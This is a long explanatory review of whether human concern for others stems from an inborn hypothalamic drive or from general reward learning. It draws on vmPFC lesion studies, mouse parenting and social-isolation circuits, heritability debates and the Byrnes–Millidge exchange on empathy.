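# Is concern for others an inborn drive or a learned value? Evidence from brain damage, dementia, Williams syndrome and oxytocin

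## What is in dispute, and what can patients tell us about it?

Some people with damage to the front of the brain work as readily as anyone for their own reward, but less readily for a stranger's. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, found this contrast in 25 patients who chose between resting and squeezing a handle for money. Some dementias also reduce concern for others, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are unusually strongly drawn to other people. Neuroscientists study such cases partly to learn where ordinary concern for others comes from, and they disagree about the answer.

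The dispute is over whether concern for others comes from a drive, meaning an inborn circuit that produces reward or discomfort when it detects a particular kind of situation, as hunger does. On the *dedicated-drive account*, humans have inborn circuits that make other people's states rewarding or painful to them, and concern for others grows out of those circuits, however much experience then shapes it. On the *general-learning account*, no inborn circuit is specific to concern for others. Instead, the brain learns what is good and bad for itself and applies those lessons to other people.

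*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint written with the safety of brain-like AI in mind, sets out a detailed version of the drive account. Beren Millidge argued for learning in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), and *Against empathy-by-default* is a direct reply. Another learning proposal is that people come to value someone's happiness when it predicts a reward for themselves. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* tests this proposal on 1,500 American adults.

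Watching healthy people does little to settle this. The National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, includes the psychologist Felix Warneken's work showing that by 18 months, toddlers will pick up a dropped object or open a door for a struggling adult, even when it takes effort and nobody rewards them. This counts against the old assumption that children start out selfish and must be trained to be altruistic. But these toddlers have also spent 18 months among people whose smiles came with food and comfort, so general learning could still explain why they help. Patients are useful because an injury or a missing stretch of DNA changes some ingredients of concern and leaves others intact.

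### Four things that "prosocial" runs together

Calling someone caring or sociable can mean at least four things. The first is that they want other people's company. The second is that they can read feelings, or work out what somebody else feels or thinks, which psychologists call theory of mind or mentalizing. The third is that they share feelings, which means they feel something because another person feels it. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reserves the word "empathy" for this third meaning and adds the condition that the empathizer knows the feeling began with the other person.

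*Prosocial motivation* here means only the willingness to give something up so that someone else benefits. It is the motive behind prosocial behaviour, which *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality* defines as voluntary action that benefits others and requires the person doing it to give something up.

These do not always occur together in ordinary life. A successful fraudster can read people's feelings well without caring about them. A person who takes on someone else's suffering too completely may want to leave the room, a reaction Singer calls empathic distress. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Claus Lamm stressed that feeling another's emotion does not automatically lead anyone to help, although the two tend to go together. Brain scans are ambiguous too. *How helping others helps us* points out that heightened activity in the regions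 for sharing pain may reflect either concern or distress. So if a patient seeks company or winces at the right moments, that is only weak evidence that the patient would give anything up for another person.

### Reward, learned value and prediction error

Both accounts rely on learning, and a little arithmetic makes it easier to see where they part. *Reward* is whatever the brain registers as good in itself, such as food to a hungry person; pain counts as negative reward. A *learned value*, V, is the worth a brain has come to assign to an act or outcome through experience. When a reward r arrives, the difference r − V is the *prediction error*, positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. The value then moves part of the way towards what actually happened:

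V ← V + α(r − V)

The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error by which the value changes.

Suppose carrying a neighbour's shopping has a learned value, V, of 2 for someone, the neighbour's delight is worth 10 to them, and α is 0.1. The error is 8, so V rises by a tenth of that, to 2.8. If the same thing happens again, V rises to 3.52, and after twenty times it is about 9.

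The dispute is mainly about where the 10 comes from. On the dedicated-drive account, an inborn circuit makes the neighbour's delight rewarding in itself. On the general-learning account, the delight feels good only because it resembles the helper's own good moments or has often come just before them.

The same rule shows why a patient who stops helping is hard to interpret. Perhaps the reward has gone, so that r is 0 and V falls by a tenth each time. Perhaps α has dropped to nearly 0, which would freeze old values and prevent new ones. Or the values may be intact but no longer affect the decision. An observer would see much the same decline in helping in each case.

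### Where the relevant regions lie

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the region in the opening example, is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets. Researchers usually credit it with weighing costs against rewards. The name is a functional label, and Lockwood and colleagues note that the region includes several areas with different cell structure, some on the inner wall where the hemispheres face each other and some further out to the side.

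The anterior cingulate cortex is also on that inner wall, curving round the front of the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Its lowest part overlaps with what many researchers call vmPFC. The anterior cingulate is active when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain, and many studies also connect it with decisions about effort.

The remaining three are deeper in the brain. The striatum, a cluster of cell groups beneath the cortex, uses the signalling molecule dopamine in learning from reward. The amygdala, inside each temporal lobe, attaches emotional significance to things, especially threats. According to work presented at the National Academies workshop, part of the striatum is involved in mice's responses to another animal's pain, and the amygdala in their responses to another's fear. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, controls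 hunger, thirst, mating and parenting. It also makes oxytocin, a hormone and signalling molecule linked to birth and bonding.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* places inborn drives in the hypothalamus and the brainstem below it, and treats the cortex, striatum and amygdala as learning systems that start out more or less blank. If that division is right, damage to the vmPFC, which is part of the cortex, affects a learning system, and a patient who stops helping has not necessarily lost an inborn drive.

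### What an injury can show

A scan of a healthy brain shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Researchers cannot damage a human brain to find out, so they turn to *natural experiments*, in which illness, accident or inheritance has already made the change. *Dyslexia* applies this method to patients who read normally until surgeons removed one patch of cortex, and read badly afterwards. If nothing else changed, that patch was necessary for normal reading, but this doesn't show that it was sufficient. Cutting both optic nerves would also end reading, even though they don't store knowledge of spelling.

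Much of the skill lies in showing that nothing else changed. The basic tool is the *dissociation*, a finding that one ability is impaired while a comparable one is spared. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a temporary dissociation in a 38-year-old woman with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in her brain so that doctors could locate the source of her seizures. When a weak current passed through one site on the underside of the left hemisphere, her accuracy at reading single words fell from 96% to 58%. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. She could still name objects, write to dictation and read numbers.

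A single dissociation like this rules out a general collapse, but reading words may simply be the most easily impaired of the tasks. The contrast between working for oneself and working for a stranger has the same problem. Healthy people also work less for strangers, so a general loss of motivation might reduce that weaker motive first.

A *double dissociation* deals with that worry by adding a group with the opposite pattern. Singer gives the standard example. Autistic people have trouble reading other minds but share others' feelings normally, once researchers allow for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. People with psychopathy can read other minds but tend to share others' feelings less. A difference in difficulty alone could not produce both patterns. People with psychopathy may still be able to share feelings, though. Valeria Gazzola told the National Academies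 workshop that they could raise the activity of their empathy-related circuits when researchers instructed them to.

Any brain injury can bring tiredness, low mood and a disrupted life, so studies need to compare patients with *lesion controls*, who have damage elsewhere in the brain, as well as with healthy people. Lockwood and colleagues tested 15 lesion controls and 40 healthy people. Bleeding around the brain caused most of the injuries in both patient groups.

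In *lesion mapping*, software divides the brain into tiny cubes called voxels and, for each voxel, compares patients who have damage there with those who don't. Lockwood and colleagues studied 45 patients and considered only voxels that were damaged in at least five of them. They also shuffled the data 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong. Most earlier vmPFC studies had fewer than ten patients, too few for this kind of map.

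The age at which a condition begins also matters. Someone injured at fifty has decades of learning behind them, and may keep values that the lost circuit once helped them learn. A condition present from birth alters the learning itself. For example, *Walking a fine line* describes scans of people born unable to feel pain. The sight of someone else in pain activated their insula (a fold of cortex at the side of the brain) and part of their cingulate, as it did in other people. They cannot have learned this response by generalising from their own physical pain, but they may have generalised from other kinds of distress, so the finding counts only against the crudest form of the general-learning account.

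### Where the method is weak

Suitable patients are rare, so studies are small and their results imprecise. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, showed photographs of child refugees to 13 patients with vmPFC damage. Before each photograph, the patients chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or outward appearance. They chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 37% for 16 healthy people. These results don't suggest that the patients avoid other people's feelings. But individuals varied so much that, with groups this small, an ordinary significance test would miss any difference below about 18 percentage points.

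Those patients had also lived with their injuries for 24 years on average (the lesion controls for 11), long enough for other circuits to take over some of the damaged tissue's functions. *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia* reports an example of such compensation, in which therapy strengthened connections elsewhere in the reading network of patients who could no longer read fluently after brain damage. A normal score years after an injury may therefore be better evidence of recovery than of what the lost tissue used to do.

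Dementia raises a different problem because the damage spreads, whereas a surgical cut has a clear boundary. By the time researchers meet the patient, the disease may have reached several regions and weakened several abilities. Matching a symptom to a region is then partly guesswork.

Even brain damage with clear boundaries affects regions far beyond them. While electrically stimulating part of a patient's brain, Marchive and colleagues recorded from 32 other sites that normally responded to words, and the response weakened or disappeared at 11 of them. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex has strong connections to the cingulate, the striatum and the amygdala. If a patient stops helping others after an injury there, the change may reflect how those regions function without a major input.

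### Why "localised" does not mean "inborn"

Even if all these difficulties were resolved, and damage to one small area reliably abolished concern for others and nothing else, it would not follow that evolution had built the area for that purpose. The example of reading shows why.

In 1892 the French neurologist Joseph Jules Déjerine described Monsieur C., who could no longer read after damage to the underside of his brain but could still write (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*). Part of that region is now called the *visual word form area*. It responds more strongly to written words than to other images, it sits in much the same place in everyone who can read, and damage to it impairs reading. The area can't have evolved for reading, although those facts alone would suggest that it had, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and mass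 literacy only a few hundred (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026, *The reading brain*). In adults who never learned to read, it responds to letters no more than to faces or objects, according to *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill*.

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before the children entered school, when none could read more than seven words a minute. A response to words emerged within the first months of lessons, in the same place as it usually does in adults. The tissue there had previously shown a weak preference for pictures of tools, which remained after it began responding to words.

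The word area develops in the same spot in child after child because its location is prepared at birth, even though reading is learned. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) compared scans of 40 babies in their first week of life with scans of 40 adults. In the newborns, the future word area was already more closely connected to the brain's language regions than the neighbouring areas for faces and scenes were. It was also more closely connected than the neighbouring object area, but only to the core language regions.

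The word area is evidence that a learned ability can have a fixed location in the brain and be lost selectively. It is not evidence that concern for others is learned, because children need lessons to read, while toddlers start helping without any. Inborn wiring might make the vmPFC the place where people work out what someone else's welfare is worth, even if they learn all of those values through experience. An injury there could still take away helping as selectively as Monsieur C.'s injury took away reading.

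## How could an inborn drive make people care about others?

An inborn circuit for hunger can easily detect a lack of food, because it changes the chemistry of the blood. A friend's sadness produces no such signal in an onlooker's blood, and recognising it takes years of learning. The dedicated-drive account therefore has to explain how a circuit specified by genes could respond to another person's sadness. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, gives the most detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised May 2026).

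### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks it starts life with learning rules and a large-scale wiring plan but almost no content. The "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail. Some of these circuits produce behaviour directly. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as a swooping bird does. Other circuits supply the learning part with rewards, the r in the learning rule. Burying nuts in autumn is rewarding to a squirrel but not to a human, even though the cortex may learn in much the same way in both.

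In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes drives from *desires*. A desire is a learned idea, such as world peace or a nap, that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. It lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, a desire with a value of 10 falls to about 1.2 after going unrewarded twenty times. If concern for others is a lasting desire, something must keep rewarding it.

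Byrnes is very confident in this division of the brain. Researchers generally agree that the brainstem contains inborn circuits and that the cortex learns, but whether the cortex starts almost empty is disputed. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that scans show genetic influences on structure and function throughout the brain, including the cortex. Byrnes replies that genes lay down the cortex's large-scale wiring, which biases each area towards learning certain kinds of pattern, and that experience supplies the patterns. The visual word form area fits this description well, since it has inborn connections but learns to respond to words.

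### Why genes cannot point to a thought

Byrnes calls the central difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online introduction to brain-like AI, he imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. His understanding of Rita, politics and the insult consists of activity in cortical cells that acquired their meanings during his life. Nothing marks that activity as an insult, but the remark still hurts, so the activity must somehow affect an inborn circuit.

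The thought "my friend is sad" raises the same problem. Genes can't connect the right cells to a reward circuit in advance, because which cells will carry the thought depends on what the person later learns. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the theory would still have to explain where a signal about the friend's sadness comes from.

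Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, generalized this difficulty in 2022. Suppose an engineer wants a program to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that will find the program's idea of a tree, because nobody knows where training will store it or in what form. Turner argued that the genome is limited in the same way. It can specify a detector for cute faces, because the cells of the retina are in predictable places, but not a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death or their family.

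Learned ideas may settle in similar places in different people, as reading does, but Turner points out that the cortex develops a very different layout in people born blind. A circuit aimed at the place where sighted people store their idea of a person would miss its target in blind people, who would then lack any values that depended on it. A predictable region would also be too coarse a target, because even within the word area, nothing fixes in advance which cells will respond to "friend" and which to "fiend". Turner's rough personal guesses at the chance that evolution had found a way round this obstacle varied between 3% and 8%.

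Miller thinks the same argument would wrongly rule out hands and immune systems, which genes build through thousands of interacting steps that no biologist can fully trace. Our failure to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death is therefore no evidence that they can't. In reply, Turner accepted that evolution favoured people who avoid death and care about their own group, but denied that genes produce these tendencies by detecting the thought itself. On that reading, the argument rules out a direct connection from genes to ideas but not an indirect one.

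That still constrains both accounts of concern for others. A dedicated drive has to start from something genes can specify, such as the rough shape of a face. It can't simply be a rule like "feel good when a friend is happy", because "friend" and "happy" are learned ideas. The general-learning account doesn't have to explain a dedicated circuit, but it can't assume an inborn instruction to treat other people's pain like one's own, because "other people" is also a learned idea. On that account, any response that carries over from oneself to others must do so through ordinary learning.

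### From a face to another person's feelings

Imprinting is a simple example of an indirect route. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is normally their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector of mother-like shapes trains a learning circuit during those hours, after which the learning stops permanently. The circuit can then recognise one particular goose. Genes determine where the circuit's output goes, so inborn reward circuits can use that output even though the genes contain no description of that goose.

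His proposal for human beings combines several mechanisms of this kind:

1. **Detectors.** Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Any of them can switch on a general signal that another person is present, which Byrnes tentatively places in the hypothalamus.
2. **Predictors.** Small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts go with which inborn reactions. Someone who jumps at the sight of a spider will soon feel uneasy on merely hearing that one is behind them. In the same way, the person signal comes to switch on at the thought of an absent friend.
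3. **Control of attention and learning.** When a detector fires, it pulls attention towards whatever set it off. Without this, someone who was daydreaming about a pop singer when a spider appeared might learn to fear the singer. Byrnes adds that inborn circuits can set a predictor's learning rate to zero, so that it goes on responding without changing.
4. **An echo of the other person's feeling.** The person signal briefly cuts off attention to one's own bodily sensations. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment is therefore likely to be about the other person.

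Byrnes illustrates the fourth and least familiar mechanism with Zoe, a tyrannical boss. Her employee has two predictors of tension. One learns from what he sees, and has learned that Zoe's arrival makes him tense. The other learns only while he is attending to his own body, and has learned the seemingly trivial association between the idea of feeling tense and being tense.

Now Zoe walks in, looking tense herself. The employee's attention shifts from his own body to her, and the idea of tension becomes active because it fits what he sees. The second predictor responds to that idea as it always does, but the person signal is on, so the steering part can treat the response as information about Zoe.

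Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It isn't empathy in Singer's sense, because it lasts a fraction of a second and the employee needn't feel anything on Zoe's behalf. The simulation also depends on the pause in learning. If the second predictor kept learning while he watched Zoe, it would repeatedly receive the idea of tension as input without any tension in his own body, and would gradually stop responding to her tension.

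The last step turns the echo into a reward. Simplified to a formula, Byrnes's circuit works like this:

reward = s × f × a × p

Here s is 1 when the person signal is on and 0 when it is off, and p is the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the observer's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If a neighbour's delight has a p of 10 and the other factors are all 1, the reward is 10, as assumed in the shopping example. If f is −1 instead, the observer dislikes the neighbour's delight and enjoys their misery, so Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit".

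He mostly doesn't specify what sets f. He suggests that it depends partly on whether good things have tended to happen around the person, such as being given food when hungry. So even in this version of the dedicated-drive account, general learning partly determines whom people care about.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the control of attention and the echo, and presents the reward circuit as speculation. Nobody has identified the cells that carry the person signal or the friend-or-enemy signal in any animal. Byrnes guesses that the second predictor is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. If he is right, an injury to the vmPFC could remove the echo and leave the inborn reward circuit intact but without its input.

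### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes sorts this circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer. Two of the resulting types matter for concern for others. *Sympathy Reward* is the pleasure people feel when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. *Approval Reward* is the pleasure or displeasure people feel when such a person seems to feel good or bad about them or what they are doing.

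One circuit could produce both the desire to be liked and concern for others, depending on when it fires. The detectors respond strongly to eye contact and to someone turning round or saying hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about the observer, so if they are pleased, it is usually with the observer. The observer then learns to want to be liked. When the circuit fires at the sight of someone absorbed in their own troubles, the observer learns to want that person to feel better.

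The two rewards often support the same act. Someone who comforts a friend may be relieved that the friend feels better and also pleased to be thanked. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains why helpers often end up happier than they were before they noticed the problem, since sympathy alone should only return them to their earlier mood. He also thinks that imagining an admired friend's approval brings a faint reward. If that is right, even an anonymous gift could be partly motivated by the wish for approval, and counting generous choices won't show which motive was behind them.

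Sympathy Reward can also work against helping. If a friend's suffering is painful to watch, helping will end the pain, but so will looking away or deciding that the friend is fine. Byrnes therefore asks why people don't just ignore a suffering friend. His answer is partly Approval Reward, since people like to think of themselves as visibly compassionate, and partly anxiety, which makes it hard to look away. He adds that love and other social drives outside this circuit may also play a role.

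The theory makes testable predictions. People who are not easily aroused should respond weakly to a stranger across the room but still respond to direct eye contact. They should therefore grow up caring more about admiration, relative to compassion, than other people do. Byrnes suggests extraverts and thrill-seekers as test cases, but he hasn't checked whether they fit the prediction and doesn't consider it strong.

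### What cell types and mouse experiments add

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers anatomical support for the division into learning and steering. It reviews atlases that sort mouse brain cells by the genes active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. Different areas of cortex mostly repeat the same types.

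Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by adding copies of a standard unit, whereas each inborn behaviour needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise order and in coordination with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

Their preprint adopts Byrnes's terms, so it isn't an independent discovery of the same division, although the pattern in the atlases doesn't depend on those terms. The pattern is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits. It can't show that any of them is for compassion, because breathing, temperature control and dozens of reflexes might account for all the variety. Chen and Macosko also cite case reports in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These reports don't identify a circuit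 for generosity, because the current affects every cell and fibre near the electrode.

Experiments on parenting in mice come closer to showing what particular cells do. According to the 2021 review *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*, virgin males often attack pups, but once they have mated and lived with a female, they carry stray pups back to the nest. Much of this parental behaviour depends on cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus that make galanin, a signalling molecule.

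*Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, a 2024 review, describes the main tests. Destroying these cells severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and activating them with light in virgin males sharply reduced the males' attacks on pups. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* (2021) adds that activating the cells also made mice retrieve and groom pups. Virgin females attacked pups after the cells were destroyed, but mice that had already mated did not, so something else must also restrain aggression in experienced parents.

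Hormones act directly on these cells. In *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (2020), prolactin, a hormone best known for milk production, excited 11 of 13 galanin cells from virgin males. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023) found that hormones acting on the same cells during pregnancy were critical for the onset of parenting. So a first-time mother's brain changes before she has any pups to learn from.

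This is the best evidence that a hypothalamic circuit can make one animal look after another. But the care is directed at pups and takes fairly fixed forms, whereas Byrnes's theory requires a reward that motivates flexible plans on behalf of friends. As evidence of such a reward, he cites experiments in which rats chose the maze arm that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they were friendly with them. He concedes that these rats may not be relying on an echo of another's feelings, and might simply find the squeak of a contented rat rewarding.

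There also seems to be a separate inborn drive for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards, and an hour's reunion satisfied the need built up over five days. In the medial preoptic nucleus, one group of cells was active during isolation and another during reunion.

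They then used light to control the isolation cells. Activating the cells made ten mice that already had company seek more of it. In a separate test, eight mice avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the cells' activity is unpleasant, like hunger. Silencing the cells in eight isolated mice reduced the rebound when they were reunited with other mice.

These results fit the definition of a drive very closely, but the drive is for company. A lonely mouse that seeks out its sister gives up nothing for her benefit. A need like this is compatible with the general-learning account, since other people would gain learned value by satisfying it, just as food gains value by satisfying hunger.

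### Does heritability settle the matter?

Liu and colleagues also compared strains of mice. After three days alone, a strain that reacts strongly to isolation had about as many isolation cells as a more moderate strain, but the cells were more active. Genetic differences can evidently change how strong a social drive is, and a dispute between Miller and Byrnes depends on whether something similar happens in people.

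In everyday terms, a trait is heritable if children resemble their parents in it more than they resemble random members of the population, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*. Twin researchers use "heritability" to mean the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and the shared family environment typically made little difference. He also reports that studies find a heritability of about 0.4 for political values, and that others find prosociality and sensitivity to injustice are heritable too.

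Miller used this evidence against a theory by Turner and Quintin Pope that people learn their values, starting from a few crude inborn rewards. If those rewards are much the same in everyone, he argued, differences between people's values should come mainly from their experiences, and genetic influence should fade as experience accumulates. Twin studies find instead that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood.

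In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes replies that inborn rewards differ from person to person, and that these differences are heritable. Two people may start with equally blank learning systems, but if helping feels better to one, that person will tend to become more helpful. Parents can do little to prevent this, because a child might enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times a day but be praised for obedience only a few times, and may not even welcome the praise.

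This view would also explain why heritability rises with age. Adults have had more time than children to try different ways of living and find those that suit their inborn rewards. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose temperament would make authoritarian politics appealing but who doesn't encounter such ideas until adulthood.

This reply answers Miller's objection, but it doesn't show that any inborn reward is specific to concern for others. Genes could make people more or less generous by altering their learning rate, sensitivity to pain or need for company, all of which are compatible with the general-learning account. They could even do so by affecting size and strength, since a small, weak child has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people.

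A heritability figure also doesn't show what causes a trait, as Moore and Shenk (2016) emphasise in *The heritability fallacy*. Genes build human feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who have lost a foot lost it through accident or illness. Similarly, an inborn drive that was equally strong in everyone would add nothing to the heritability of kindness. Miller's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people's values come from upbringing alone, but neither the dedicated-drive account nor the general-learning account depends on that idea.

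## Could learning alone produce it, and how would patients tell the two accounts apart?

A newborn's most obvious inborn rewards concern its own body, such as milk, warmth and relief from pain. The general-learning account has to explain how a brain that starts with rewards like these comes to value a stranger's comfort enough to give something up for it. Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks the brain learns this by mistake.

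### How value might spill over

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* starts from a mismatch between the cortex, which describes each situation through the activity of an enormous number of cells, and the reward signal, which is little more than a single number. Nobody lives long enough to discover the reward for every situation, so the brain must estimate most of them. Millidge argues that it does this with a *reward model*, a learned rule that predicts the reward from the cortex's description of a real or imagined situation. For example, someone who once touched a hot stove can predict that a campfire will hurt without touching it.

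The estimate for a new situation depends on which familiar situations it resembles. Millidge expects an efficient brain to represent "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" with many of the same cells, because most of what it knows about injuries is true whoever has them. Otherwise it would have to learn every concept separately for itself and for other people, which would take at least twice the storage and experience. The two representations are therefore similar. Once the reward model has learned that "I am hurt" is bad, it rates "you are hurt" as bad too, although the observer's own body is unharmed. In Millidge's view, this error motivates people to help.

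Millidge explains flinching separately. A second predictor, mainly in the amygdala, learns which situations come before pain. When it makes the same error, people wince at other people's injuries. Working out what someone else is thinking requires neither system. So his theory also allows for a patient who still winces at an injury but no longer cares enough to help, and that combination wouldn't be evidence of an inborn drive.

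If value spills over because of resemblance, concern should be stronger for those more like oneself. Millidge points out that people feel more for members of their own group and for species closely related to ours. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food when doing so shocked another rat. These findings fit his theory but don't favour it over the dedicated-drive account. An inborn detector of human faces and voices would also respond more to a person than to a fish, and the rats may have just disliked the noise.

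### How other people's welfare might predict one's own

Another learning theory doesn't involve a mistake. In *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a discussion thread about Byrnes's reply to Millidge, one commenter imagines a very social species whose young can't look after themselves. If pleasing an adult makes a child more likely to be fed, the adult's happiness predicts the child's own, so the child learns to value the adult's happiness.

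Under the update rule, the learned value of a cue settles near the average reward that comes with the cue. Suppose half of a mother's good moods bring her child a reward of 1 and the rest bring nothing. Her good mood will come to have a value of about 0.5 for the child, even with no inborn circuit that responds to her happiness.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, explains shared feelings in a similar way. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), she argues that people learn to link the outward signs of an emotion with the experience of having it. A crying baby, for example, hears crying while feeling distressed. Babies can't see their own faces, but adults copy their expressions, which lets the babies connect a smile or a frown with what they are feeling. In one study Heyes cites, babies and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face, and the caregiver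 did the copying in 79% of cases. Adults continue to form such links whenever they react to something together, as football fans do.

Her best evidence comes from cases where past experience determines whether a feeling spreads. Rats that see another rat get shocked freeze only if they have been shocked themselves. Newborns cry more when they hear other newborns cry than when they hear older babies, and in one study they cried most at recordings of their own cries. Learning from their own crying would explain this pattern, which would be odd if the response had evolved for other people's distress.

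In a 1982 experiment, researchers repeatedly paired another person's distress with something pleasant for the observer. After 16 trials of these reversed pairings, observers' faces and bodily reactions showed indifference, or even something like envy or sadism. But all this evidence is about catching other people's feelings. Heyes holds that slower, more deliberate processes determine whether the observer then helps, so her theory explains one ingredient of concern but not prosocial motivation itself.

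### Why spillover might not last

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes objects that brains are good at correcting this kind of mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, and people pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. A child who loves tofu may look forward to a first piece of feta, but will learn from the first bite whether feta tastes good.

Byrnes then compares "me eating tofu" with "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". These also have something in common, but only the first fills the observer's stomach. A brain that can tell the two situations apart can learn a different value for each. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes expects the pleasure to fade quickly because the baby feels no hug.

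The update rule shows how quickly. Suppose a person's own benefit is worth 1 to them, and spillover initially makes someone else's benefit worth 0.6. The learning rate is 0.1, and the observer receives no reward when the other person benefits. The first prediction error is −0.6, so the value falls by a tenth, to 0.54. After n such outcomes it is

V = 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.21 after ten outcomes and about 0.07 after twenty. A larger initial spillover makes little difference. Even if it started at 0.9, it would be down to 0.11 after twenty outcomes.

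This calculation may be unfair to Millidge, because it treats the two values as separate and his argument depends on their overlap. Suppose instead that whenever one value changes, the other changes by 60% as much, and that benefits to oneself alternate with benefits to others. Each benefit to oneself then partly restores the value of benefits to others. That value declines more slowly, but it still falls to 0.14 after twenty outcomes of each kind and to 0.02 after sixty.

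Spillover would last indefinitely only if the brain couldn't distinguish the two situations at all. It would then learn a single average value for both, 0.5 if they were equally common. But this would also halve the value of the person's own dinner, which would be harmful because animals need to eat.

Some observations of young children fit Byrnes's argument. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that in nurseries, younger toddlers rarely caught one another's distress and older toddlers never did. Apparent indifference was more common. Spillover with nothing to sustain it should fade with age like this, but the older children may simply have learned to ignore crying that they heard every day. Catching distress also isn't the same as being willing to help.

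People can imagine someone else's feelings without sharing them. A commenter in the same discussion thread describes coming from behind to win a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay, and smiling. The commenter understands the feeling, but something else determines whether thinking about it is pleasant or unpleasant.

### Does kindness keep paying?

Byrnes raises a similar objection to the example of the dependent child. If children learn to value their parents' happiness because it brings them rewards, that value should fade once the rewards stop, just as spillover does. Yet adults go on valuing their parents' happiness after they stop needing them. Byrnes contrasts this with driving, which he avoided as a boy because it was dangerous and illegal, but started without a second thought once he was old enough. He also doubts that the lesson would extend to strangers. He called his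 parents "mom and dad", but he didn't go on to call everyone else that.

The commenter replies that kindness continues to be rewarded in almost every setting, so adults value it because they still correctly predict a reward. This explains kindness among friends and colleagues well, since they can return favours, but it is less convincing for someone who gives anonymously to a stranger and can expect nothing back.

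Matthew Barnett, another participant, suggests how learning might explain such cases. He argues that in a well-run society, people discover that harming others rarely benefits them, and come to treat this lesson as a moral principle. They then keep the principle when their circumstances change. He suspects that people adopt such principles partly because others are more willing to trust someone who thinks stealing is wrong than someone who merely thinks it unwise.

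Byrnes answers that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually sensible, but nobody treats them as moral principles. In his view, moral rules differ because following them brings Approval Reward. Barnett replies that people moralise whatever others teach them to moralise. This may explain which rules become moral, but not why the teaching works so well. If it works because children want approval, Barnett's theory still relies on a social reward, though not necessarily one specific to other people's welfare.

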